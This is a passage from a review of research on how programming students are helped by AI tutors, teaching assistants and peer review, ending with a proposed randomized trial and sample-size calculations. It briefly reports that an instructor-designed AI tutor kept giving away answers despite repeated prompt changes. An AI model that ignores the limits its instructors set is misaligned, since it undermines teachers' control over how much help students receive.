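Students who leave are no worse off than if the course had given them an unrestricted tutor, except that they lose the course tutor's knowledge of the course. The teacher loses more, because the course's logs no longer include requests from the students who most need help, and the students who remain make the class look more diligent than it is. A "See Solution" button like the one in Kapoor's course keeps those requests in the logs and gives an explanation with the code, although half the students there pressed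 it. Marwan's timing rule suggests showing the button only after a student has been stuck for longer than most, a compromise that none of these studies tried.

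## How does help from teaching assistants or peer review compare?

Restricted AI tutors follow general rules about how much to tell a student. A TA can look at the student's screen, ask what she has tried and judge how much help she needs, but in practice TAs often hand over the solution too.

### What TAs do when a student brings a bug

Krause-Levy, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *An Exploration of Student-Tutor Interactions in Computing*, studied recordings of TA sessions at the University of California San Diego. TAs could record their sessions because the pandemic had moved all teaching onto Zoom. The researchers picked three recordings at random for most of the 36 TAs, replaced any that were not about a faulty program, and analysed 106 in all. Most came from an introductory Java course and the rest from a later course in C and assembly language.

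| What happened in the session | Introductory course (82 sessions) | Later course (24 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| The TA stated the solution | 65% | 63% |
| The student worked out the solution | 24% | 21% |
| The TA helped the student debug | 16% | 4% |
| The TA asked at least one guiding question | 32% | 38% |
| The TA traced an example or drew a diagram | 23% | 58% |
| The TA asked a question to test the student's understanding | 5% | 25% |
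| Someone ran the student's program | 54% | 50% |

The researchers' example of stating the solution is a TA who tells a student to change `i <= arr.length` to `i < arr.length` and adds that this should fix it. That is a code-only answer given aloud, about as short as the repair to isRepeated. But the 65% also includes TAs who guided the student most of the way before stating the solution, and the researchers did not count how often TAs explained it, so the figure is not the share of code-only answers.

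More worryingly, in about four sessions out of five, the TA neither debugged the program with the student nor talked about how to debug. With isRepeated, much of the work is finding an input such as 4, 7, 9 that makes the function fail, and then tracing what happens. A student whose TA reads the code silently and points to the inner loop gets no practice at this, even if the TA then explains the fault well.

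Poor training does not adequately explain this. All the TAs had passed the course they were helping with, and the university required training that told them not to give students answers. TAs in the two courses had done the job more than five times on average. They also knew they were on camera and could choose which recordings to upload, which would tend to make the uploaded sessions look better than typical ones.

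The 65% is not directly comparable to the 55% of chatbot replies that Lee and colleagues rated as complete solutions, because a TA session is a whole conversation and a reply is a single message. If each reply independently had a 55% chance of containing a solution, a student who sent three messages would get at least one solution about 91% of the time. Replies in one conversation are not independent, and the students using the chatbot were doing different work, but an unrestricted chatbot probably gives solutions in more of its conversations than these TAs did.

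In sessions observed at the University of Florida, TAs explained much more than a code-only answer does. *Exploring Undergraduate Computing Tutors' Pedagogical Practices* (Ciego, Steiert and Kapoor, 2026) covers 52 sessions with seven TAs. The TAs explained something in 42 sessions and asked questions in 41. Most often they explained what the student's program was doing, or what it would do after a change. In 16 sessions a TA used the student's keyboard or mouse, and in six of these the TA edited the code.

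These findings are consistent with the San Diego recordings, because a TA can explain a solution while giving it away. The Florida observers counted explanations but not solutions. In 23 sessions a TA prompted the student to edit the code, sometimes very specifically. One TA asked, "Can you multiply 255.0 and add 255?", which is a correction phrased as a question.

The Florida TAs had also volunteered and had an observer present. Two of them accounted for 34 of the 52 sessions. They were at their best when helping students start an assignment. When a program had a bug, they tended to find the suspicious code, have the student change it, run the program and try again if it still failed. Ciego and colleagues cite a study by Malysheva and others in which TAs for a more advanced course often read from their own old solutions.

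A student who takes isRepeated to a TA will probably leave with a working function and may well hear why it works, but she is less likely to learn how to find the next bug herself.

### Why TAs give the answer

TAs have several reasons to be quick. Villegas Molina, Kim and colleagues interviewed ten of them for *Undergraduate Computing Tutors' Perceptions of their Roles, Stressors, and Barriers to Effectiveness* (2025). The TAs remembered being trained to solve problems by asking questions, but they also described identifying or providing solutions as part of their role, alongside supporting learning and giving emotional support. They said the job was stressful partly because of the number of students waiting, too little time to prepare, and the feeling that they had to read a student's mind.

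Long queues can explain much of why TAs tell students the fix instead of guiding them to it. Krause-Levy and colleagues mention that more than 60 students were sometimes waiting at once. If six TAs spend ten minutes on each student in a queue of 60, the last students wait an hour and a half, compared with less than half an hour at three minutes each. In ten minutes a student might trace 4, 7, 9 through isRepeated with some prompting, but in three a TA barely has time to tell her to start the inner loop at i + 1.

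TAs are students themselves, and Krause-Levy and colleagues suspect that some give answers because they want their peers to like them. The researchers had no record of how long the queue was during each session, so they could not check whether TAs gave more solutions when it was long.

Students contribute to the problem too. Kapoor and colleagues point out that what students expect from TAs does not always match what the course wants them to learn. *Student Expectations of Tutors in Computing Courses* (Lim, Krause-Levy and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 15 students in a data structures course at the same university as the recorded TAs. The students meant different things by "the answer", and the paper divides the process of fixing a program into five stages. The table applies these stages to isRepeated, with invented replies.

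| Stage | What a TA might say | Part of the work |
|---|---|---|
| What the issue is | "The function compares an element with itself." | Identifying the problem |
| Why it is an issue | "An element always equals itself, so the function returns 1 at once." | Identifying the problem |
| Where it occurs | "Look at where the inner loop starts." | Could belong to either |
| How to fix it, in general terms | "Start the inner loop one place further on." | Fixing the problem |
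| The exact fix | `for (j = i + 1; j < length; j++)` | Fixing the problem |

Most of the students did not count identifying the problem as part of the answer, so they were content to let a TA do it. A student who hears the first two replies in the table has little left to work out, but she could truthfully say that the TA never gave her the answer. This may be one reason students and TAs can both feel that a session went well when the student did no debugging.

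None of the 15 students expected a TA to give only the answer every time. Several wanted the answer with an explanation, some of them only when they were very stuck. They disagreed widely about what counted as very stuck. One student gave up after a minute or two, and another after a few hours.

Many students admitted that they would rather think for themselves early in the week but would want a direct answer on the last day, even though they knew they would learn less. Students also noticed that TAs gave more immediate corrections when the queue was long. Queues are longest just before a deadline, when students most want answers, so TAs then have the least time to offer any other kind of help.

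Fifteen paid volunteers from one course cannot show how common these attitudes are. Still, students have little reason to falsely admit that they would put a grade ahead of understanding.

### Pressing a TA for the answer

Students can game a TA in much the same way as software. A student who joins a long queue an hour before the deadline, asks for the fix and leaves without thinking about it has exploited the pressure on the TA to get past the exercise. Krause-Levy and colleagues also saw students who began by reporting what the last TA had told them, blamed that advice for their error, and showed little or no sign of having tried anything since. This resembles asking a chatbot for one repair after another, though the last TA may really have given bad advice.

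Nobody has counted how often students game TAs, so we can't say whether they do it less than with AI tutors, but there are reasons to expect that they do. A student has to wait for a TA, who can ask her to explain a line before going on and may remember her from yesterday. The student may also be embarrassed to press a person for the whole solution.

But embarrassment also keeps away students who need help. *Outcomes, Perceptions, and Interaction Strategies of Novice Programmers Studying with ChatGPT* (Penney, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Reeves and Sperling of 226 students in an educational psychology class. Higher-performing students tended to seek help in person more often, while lower-performing students made more use of online options such as discussion boards. If the same is true in programming courses, the struggling students whom teachers most want TAs to reach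 may be the least likely to use them.

### Human and AI help side by side

Few experiments compare human and AI help directly, and none of those described here compares code-only answers with a TA's help. In *Factors Influencing Students' Help-Seeking Behavior while Programming with Human and Computer Tutors* (2017), Thomas Price and colleagues interviewed 15 students who had solved two programming problems with help from a person and from a computer, to learn why students seek or avoid each kind of help. The study produced hypotheses but did not measure which kind of help taught students more.

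Penney and colleagues measured how much 20 students from introductory programming courses learned about pointers, which are variables in C that hold the memory address of another value. Ten students spent ten minutes questioning GPT-3.5, the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The other ten questioned a person with formal computer science education over Discord, a text chat service. Everyone took the same short quiz before and after.

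Average scores rose both with ChatGPT and with the human tutor, but neither rise was statistically significant (p = 0.11 and p = 0.055, respectively). The gains did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.74). However, with ten students per group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about d = 1.32 or more, which would put the average student in one group ahead of about 90% of the other. Detecting a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5) would have taken about 64 students per group.

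The students with ChatGPT improved by a moderate amount, and the study was too small to tell whether that was luck, so it does not support Penney and colleagues' inference that chatbots alone are unlikely to boost learning. The groups were also not well matched, since nine of the ten students with the human tutor were graduate students, compared with six of the ten with ChatGPT.

The students' behavior in those ten minutes is more informative. Those with ChatGPT typed brief questions, received long replies and rarely reworded a question to get a better answer. Those with the human tutor described their situation more fully and received explanations that addressed it. Students doubted ChatGPT's accuracy but preferred it for basic questions because they felt less anxious asking it. The human tutor could only type, whereas a TA sitting beside a student can see her code and notice when she looks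 lost.

A larger experiment compared TAs with automatic tests shortly before ChatGPT was widely used. Kristiansen, Nicolajsen and Brabrand (2023), in *Feedback on Student Programming Assignments*, randomly assigned 117 first-semester students in Copenhagen to three rooms. Everyone had about an hour to write a program that prints the numbers up to 1,000, replacing those divisible by 3 or 5 with words and restarting the count at every hundred. One room had two TAs, another had a website that ran tests and reported little more than pass or fail, and the third had both.

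| | TAs only | Automatic tests only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 39 | 42 | 36 |
| Passed every test | About 30% | 45% | More than 60% |
| Median time spent, in minutes | 51 | 47 | 34 |

Students with both kinds of help wrote significantly more correct programs than those with TAs alone, and finished faster. The other differences in the table could be due to chance. Students with TAs alone were at a disadvantage because the researchers marked every program with the same tests that the other two rooms could use while working. Eight of the 16 students in the TA room who passed no tests handed in code that did not compile, which the website would have reported immediately.

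Two TAs shared between 39 students for an hour or slightly longer can give each student only three or four minutes. That ratio is normal for this university, and it may explain why so few students in the TA room finished. A student with an AI tutor has it to herself for the whole hour. But nobody in Copenhagen took an unaided test, so the experiment shows only which kind of help got more programs finished.

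The broadest comparison of AI and human feedback on learning in general is Kaliisa and colleagues' meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier results) of 41 studies. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) reports that it found no significant overall difference in performance between students who received AI feedback and those who received human feedback. Students tended to think better of the human feedback. Results varied widely between studies, and in most comparisons of this kind the AI and the person give different advice at different speeds, so any difference could come from the advice, the speed or the knowledge that a person wrote it.

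### The same feedback from an "AI" and a "TA"

Morris and Maes separated these causes by giving people feedback from the same AI under different labels. They recruited 148 adults online, about half of whom had never programmed. Everyone worked through four short lessons on drawing pictures with code, and Claude Sonnet 4 commented on each program. One group was told truthfully that the comments came from an AI and received them after 5 seconds. A second group was told the same but waited 60 seconds. The third also waited 60 seconds but was told that a human TA had written the comments.

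People who believed their feedback came from a TA spent an average of 948 seconds on each lesson, compared with 741 for those who had waited equally long for feedback labelled as AI (d = 0.61, p = 0.013). The difference did not meet the researchers' planned threshold of p < 0.01, which they set because they were testing five measures of behaviour.

It also leaves out 23 of the 50 people who saw the TA label, because they did not believe it. They spent less time on the lessons than people who knew they were dealing with an AI (d = 0.70) and wrote simpler programs (d = 0.77). About a quarter of them said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with a tenth or fewer in the other groups.

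Telling people that a TA had written the feedback did not make them work longer on average, according to a rough estimate that combines those who believed it with those who didn't. The 27 who believed it worked 0.61 standard deviations longer than the AI group, and the 23 who didn't worked 0.70 standard deviations less, which averages out to almost exactly zero.

The researchers assigned labels at random, but participants decided for themselves whether to believe them. Believers and disbelievers had similar programming experience and similar opinions of AI beforehand, which is evidence against pre-existing differences between the groups. However, the researchers asked about belief only after the lessons, and people who enjoyed the lessons may have been more willing to believe that a person had been reading their code.

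The experiment had no unaided test, and students who spend more time on a lesson don't necessarily learn more. But it does suggest that students' wish to work for a real person, if it exists, depends on trusting that the person is there. That trust should come more easily in a course where students know their TAs by name than in an online experiment, though it could become harder if TAs start pasting in chatbot-written feedback.

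### Why the reviewer may learn more than the reviewed

In peer review, a student gets help from a classmate who may know no more than she does, so for her it may be a weak substitute for a TA. In research that Penney and colleagues summarise, students rated code explanations by an early language model as clearer and more accurate than their classmates'. In another study they cite, GPT-3.5 correctly identified at least one error in faulty programs 93% of the time, and undergraduate TAs could not tell its explanations from those written by students. A student who only wants to know what is wrong with isRepeated has little reason to prefer a classmate to a chatbot.

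The better argument for peer review is that it helps the student who writes the review. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) breaks writing a good hint into three steps: finding the mistake, connecting it to the misunderstanding behind it, and suggesting a way forward without giving the solution.

A student reviewing a classmate's buggy isRepeated function first has to find an input that makes it fail, such as 4, 7, 9, and trace the loops to see why. Then she has to guess what her classmate was thinking, perhaps that the inner loop should start at the outer loop's current position. Finally, she has to write a question like "Which two elements does your function compare first?", which is hard to do without understanding the bug.

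The reviewer has therefore done the debugging that TAs in the San Diego recordings mostly did for their students. She has also had to explain the code, and the students who learned most from worked examples were those who explained the steps to themselves. The classmate who receives her hint has done less of this work.

This reasoning is weaker for reviewers who cannot find the bug, because they have nothing to explain. Struggling students often cannot trace a simple loop, so they may learn the least from reviewing. They may also most need reviews from others.

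### Writing hints alone, with AI, or with AI afterwards

Singh and colleagues tested whether AI helps or hinders students who write hints for others. The 97 participants were graduate students, about 31 years old on average, in an online course on handling data in Python. Twice during the course, each student saw a correct solution to a recent assignment, usually their own, beside a similar but faulty program from an earlier year. They then had to write a hint for whoever had written the faulty program.

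The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups. One group wrote hints alone, and another could click a button at any time to see a hint by GPT-4. The third had to write a hint before seeing GPT-4's, then revised their own. The researchers included some poor AI hints to see whether students would notice.

| | Alone | AI hint on demand | AI hint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final hints that identified none of the mistakes | 45% | 25% | 12.5% |
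| Median minutes on the first hint | 11 | 12 | 28 |
| Median minutes on the second hint | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Average score on a later test, out of 10 | 5.70 | 4.75 | 5.67 |

Students who saw a GPT-4 hint after writing their own produced significantly better final hints than those who worked alone. Some of that quality came from the AI, since these students could see its hint while revising. The later test is a better guide to what they had learned, and the three groups did not differ significantly on it (p = 0.18).

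The students with AI on demand had the lowest average, which would fit the worry that easy access to help makes people think less. By a rough calculation, they were about half a standard deviation behind those who worked alone, but the plausible range runs from 1.2 standard deviations behind to 0.1 ahead. Only 62 of the 97 students took the test, because a printing mistake in the syllabus led some to think it was optional. The researchers compared 55 of them, choosing students with similar scores on an earlier test. Those who took the test may have been more diligent than those who did not. Hint writing was also a small part of the course.

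All three groups wrote hints, so the experiment does not show that writing them teaches more than doing something else, such as another exercise. It also was not full peer review, because nobody received the hints. The clearer finding is that when the GPT-4 hint missed a mistake, most students in both AI groups missed it too, even an obvious one such as rounding a result against the assignment's instructions.

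Seeing the AI's hint could also make a student's own hint worse. One student first asked whether the author was using the right column of data and what that column represented, which would have made the author think. After reading the AI hint, the student gave the answer away by naming the column to use. About 39% of the students who revised their hints made them worse in some respect, though they often improved them in others.

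### Empty reviews

Students can game peer review by writing a comment that could apply to almost any program, such as "Good job, maybe check your loops," without examining the code. In the hint-writing course, students earned points worth 5% of the grade for completing each assignment, regardless of the hint's quality. Some students who worked alone wrote vague hints that missed even trivial mistakes, and Singh and colleagues concluded that they had put in little effort and written the hints to collect the points.

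It is hard to tell whether a vague review reflects low effort, because a student who spent twenty minutes looking for the error without finding it might write one too. The evidence of low effort is a little stronger in the group with AI on demand, where about 17% seemed to disregard the AI hint after opening it. Some of these students wrote hints that identified no mistakes, even though they had been shown a correct explanation. Others wrote good hints anyway, so disregarding the AI was not in itself a sign of laziness.

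Chatbots also let students submit detailed, correct reviews without thinking about them. A few students in the course just reworded the AI's hint. The researchers could compare the two texts, but a teacher can't do that when a student pastes a classmate's program into a private chatbot and submits the reply. The reviewer learns nothing from writing such a review, even if the classmate finds it useful.

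Teachers could make empty reviews harder to write by asking for something specific, such as an input for which the classmate's program fails and the result it should give. For isRepeated, that could be the input 4, 7, 9 and the result 0, which software could check. This would catch a student who writes "check your loops", but not one who gets the input from a chatbot. To find out whether she understands it, a teacher or TA would have to ask her to trace the program in person, which takes time that TAs are already short of.

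## What experiment would compare these kinds of help fairly?

A fair experiment would randomly assign beginners to different kinds of help with the same exercises, then test everyone without help. Existing trials usually compare a general chatbot with web search or no AI, so they cannot separate the effects of the code, the explanations and the time students saved.

### What current evaluations miss

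*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) sorts 88 studies of conversational AI tutors by the strongest claim each could support. Of these, 76 had at least some evidence that the tutor's replies were good teaching, such as expert ratings. Ten measured learning in real students, and only one tested transfer to new problems or memory after a delay. Many of the papers describe one component of a tutor and were not designed to measure learning, but even among the 34 that reported some outcome for the learner or the task, 24 did not measure learning.

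*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a "stock–formation gap." AI companies' usage data cover millions of conversations, but these come mostly from skilled people using abilities they already have (the "stock"), so the data don't show whether anyone is forming new ones. Controlled experiments do test this, but those in the review had at most about a thousand participants.

The review also distinguishes the help that researchers assign from the thinking a student does. Students can ignore a tutor's hints or study finished code, so an experiment has to assign the help and record how students use it. The review proposes comparing answers, hints, feedback on a student's attempt and evaluation of that attempt. That comparison would not separate the effect of code from the effect of its explanation, or compare AI help with human help, so a trial of code-only answers needs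 different groups.

### Six groups and what each comparison isolates

The trial could run in introductory courses at several universities while students learn loops and arrays. For four weeks, students would spend one supervised 50-minute lab a week on exercises like isRepeated. After a pretest, a computer would randomly assign each student to one of six groups, with a similar mix of weaker and stronger students in each.

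All six groups would get automatic tests, and one group would get nothing else. Three groups could also press a button for a corrected version of their program. One of these would get only the code, another would get the code with a short explanation, and the third would have to explain in writing why the code works before copying it. The fifth group would have TAs in the room, and students in the sixth would review one another's programs.

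The software should have the model write the code and the explanation together for everyone, then hide the explanation from students who should not see it. That keeps the code the same across the three groups. Students should get a button instead of a chat, because in a chat they could ask for the explanation. Instructions to the model are too weak to prevent this. An instructor in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* changed the prompt several times, but the AI still gave away answers to discussion questions.

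| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Code only and tests only | The effect of receiving a finished solution |
| Code with explanation and code only | The effect of reading the reasons |
| Code with a question and code only | The effect of having to produce the reasons |
| Code with a question and code with explanation | Whether producing reasons teaches more than reading them |
| TA and tests only | The effect of having a TA available |
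| TA and code with explanation | The difference between a person and a simple AI tutor, including conversation and waiting time |
| Peer review and tests only | The combined effect of reviewing and being reviewed |

The other eight pairs differ in several ways at once. The researchers could separate the effect of reviewing from that of being reviewed by randomly choosing half the peer-review group to write reviews without receiving any. Students who explain the code should get no feedback on what they write, because feedback would itself be an explanation. Without feedback, the question is weaker than Sankaranarayanan's version, which rejected poor answers.

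### What to measure

The exercise score is the share of automatic tests a student passes in the labs. It shows which kind of help gets programs finished, but it favours code-only help regardless of what students learn. Suppose 60% of students can solve an exercise with test results alone. In the code-only group, the other 40% can paste in the corrected program, which puts that group 40 points ahead of a group given only test results, even if nobody learns anything from pasting.

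Even help that teaches can improve results much more on the exercise itself than on later questions. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi (2025) studied 165 British pupils who got either a written hint or a chat with a tutor after a wrong answer in mathematics. On a second try at the same question, 91% of those who had chatted with a human tutor were right, compared with 65% of those given a hint. On the first question of the next topic, 61% and 56% were right.

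The trial therefore needs unaided tests, one straight after the last lab and another about two weeks later. A suitable task is to write a function that checks whether any two elements of an array add up to 10. Like isRepeated, it needs an inner loop that starts at i + 1. If the loop started at i, the function would add the 5 in the array [5, 3] to itself and wrongly report a match. For the transfer task, students could write the function that compares two arrays, where the inner loop has to start at 0.

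Taking the immediate test is also practice, which could change scores on the delayed test. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a proposed protocol for studying how people learn to check claims with AI, suggests a delay of 7 to 14 days and randomly excusing some participants from the immediate test. If half of each group skipped it, the researchers could see whether taking it had affected the delayed scores.

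Every test has to be supervised. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that after ChatGPT's release, students' scores on mathematical word problems rose in unsupervised work but fell in supervised work. The researchers in the 19-university trial had to exclude ten class-terms (a class-term is one class in one term) from their analysis of learning because some exams unexpectedly allowed AI.

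To look for gaming, the software would record whether students ask for code before trying anything, how soon they submit it, and whether they change it. *RelianceScope* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to classify such records. It rates how a student asks for help and, separately, how she uses the reply, as passive, active or constructive. Pasting code and retyping it character by character both count as passive use. Among 79 students in a web programming course, the most dependent pattern accounted for 44% of interactions.

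Pasting can be compared only among the three groups that receive code. Observers could record another sign, asking for help before any attempt, in the TA group too. As noted in the review of skill formation, the records have to differ between students within a group, or they would show only which software each student had.

### How many students the trial needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, while allowing a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. Columbia University's *Power Tools for Epidemiologists* derives the sample size from these two figures. A result is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that line 80% of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away. With n students in each group and the effect measured in standard deviations, the standard error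 is √(2/n), so:

```
d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)
n = 2 × 2.8² / d²  =  about 15.7 / d²
```

*Sixteen S-squared over D-squared* (Lehr, 1992) rounds the 15.7 to 16 so that researchers can remember it. The table applies the formula to the six groups.

| What the trial should detect | Students per group | All six groups |
|---|---|---|
| A difference of d = 0.5 between two groups | 63 | 378 |
| A difference of d = 0.2 | 393 | 2,358 |
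| A difference of d = 0.2, testing five planned comparisons at the 1% level | 584 | 3,504 |
| An effect that differs by 0.2 between the weaker and stronger halves of the class | about 1,570 | about 9,420 |

An effect of d = 0.2 would move an average student past about 58% of the comparison group. That is worth detecting when the help is inexpensive, but small trials can't reliably detect it. *It's Complicated* (2026) cites a study of 33 students that found no significant differences between an AI tutor, a general chatbot and no AI. With 11 students per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about d = 1.2 or more.

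The third row adjusts for the number of comparisons. Six groups form 15 pairs, and testing every pair at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 37% of the time. Choosing five comparisons in advance and testing each at the 1% level limits that risk to 5%.

Finding out whether struggling students lose the most takes four times as many students as estimating the overall effect with the same precision, because researchers have to estimate the effect separately in each half of the class. Each estimate uses half the students, which doubles its variance (the square of its standard error), and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Brookes, Whitely and colleagues (2004), in *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials*, calculated that a trial with 80% power to detect an overall effect has only 29% power to detect a difference of the same size between subgroups.

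Testing each half separately can mislead, because the effect can easily reach significance in one half and just miss it in the other. In simulations by Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), reported in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, this method suggested a difference between subgroups in 7% to 66% of trials where none existed. The reporting guideline *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* therefore recommends testing whether the two effects differ significantly from each other.

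If "struggling" means the bottom quarter of the class instead of the bottom half, the trial needs about a third more students. This follows from the formula for unequal subgroups in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013).

Adjusting for a pretest that correlates at 0.7 with the final test removes about half the variation in scores, so the trial needs about half as many students. With about 1,600 students in total, a comparison of two groups, code only and code with explanation, could then show whether weaker students benefit more from the explanation. That is feasible, since the 19-university trial enrolled 7,200. However, that trial assigned whole classes to groups and had only 44 class-terms with usable exams, too few to tell which AI designs worked best.

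### What could spoil the comparison

Students in any group could turn to an outside chatbot. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimated that 13% of the people who were not supposed to have AI used it anyway. Some left direct evidence, and others left the page during the task and had their word count jump. If 13% of the tests-only group got code elsewhere, an effect of 0.2 would shrink to about 0.17, and the trial would need about a third more students. Supervised labs reduce the problem. Bergh and Vassar blocked the main AI sites and turned off the AI features in Google's search. But a supervised lab cannot show what students do with the same help at home.

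Dropout is harder to prevent. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a school science trial, 28% of pupils with the tutor and 33% without it never took the final test. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports nearly equal rates for its two groups, 26.2% and 26.7%. Similar rates are reassuring, but weaker pupils could still leave one group and stronger pupils the other.

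Holding the tests in class time would keep more students in the trial. If 30% still left, the researchers would have to recruit 562 per group to end up with 393. They could also check how much unequal losses might matter. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) did this check in an experiment where 85 people with AI and 83 without remained after exclusions. It removed the two lowest scorers from the AI group, leaving 83 in each group. This made it harder to conclude that AI did harm, but the AI group still solved fewer problems (78% compared with 89%).

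Students will know whether a person or a program is helping them, and the labelling experiment by Morris and Maes suggests that this can affect how long they work. Google and Eedi connected pupils to a human tutor or a supervised AI tutor through the same chat system, which removes many differences in how the help arrives. But a trial run that way would not test what TAs do in labs. It would be better to leave the TAs in the room and have automatic tests mark the unaided work. Any human graders should not know which group a student was in, as in Bergh and Vassar's study.

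TAs also differ from one another, so a trial with only two would measure those two people. Even with many TAs, students who share one tend to end up with similar scores, unlike students who press a button for help. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Partially Nested Randomized Controlled Trials in Education Research* explains how to plan and analyse such trials. If each TA has 20 students and differences between TAs account for 5% of the variation in scores, the TA group needs about 770 students instead of 393, and about 39 TAs. The researchers should record the sessions to see how often the TAs just state the fix.

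Finally, the groups would take different amounts of time. Bergh and Vassar's students spent an average of 16 minutes on the tasks with ChatGPT and 24 with web search. The researchers chose not to adjust for this because saving time is part of ChatGPT's effect. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* gave everyone the same 35 minutes, to measure how much students learn in a fixed time. The labs could do the same by giving students who finish early more exercises on the same topic.

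At one TA for every 20 students, a group of 393 also needs about 67 paid hours over the four labs. That costs about $1,100 at the rate implied by Denny and colleagues' figures, about $17 an hour. Two AI requests per student in each lab would cost less than $300 at the prices in the same study. The difference is only about $2 a student, so finding enough TAs could be a bigger obstacle than paying them.

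### What each result would mean

| Possible result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Code only matches TAs on the exercises but falls behind on the delayed test | Finished code gets students past exercises, while TAs leave them better able to work alone |
| Code only beats tests only on the exercises and matches it on the delayed test | The code helped students finish without measurable harm, but taught them nothing extra |
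| Code only falls behind tests only on the delayed test | Working on the exercise taught students something that the code took away |
| Code only beats tests only on the delayed test | Students can learn from bare code as they do from a worked example |
| Code with explanation beats code only on the delayed test | Making tutors explain their code is a cheap improvement |
| Code with a question beats code with explanation on the delayed test | Students learn more by working out the reasons than by reading them |
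| The explanation helps weaker students most, and the question helps stronger ones most | Tutors should explain first and ask for explanations later |
| A group leads on the delayed test but not on the transfer task | Students remembered the pattern without the reason for it |
| A group shows fewer signs of gaming but no better delayed scores | The help changed students' behaviour without improving their learning |

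A tie on the delayed test would be the hardest result to interpret. With 393 students per group, a measured difference of zero would be compatible with a true difference of up to 0.14 standard deviations in either direction. The researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is small enough to ignore. They would need about 1,700 students per group to show that two groups differ by less than 0.1 standard deviations.
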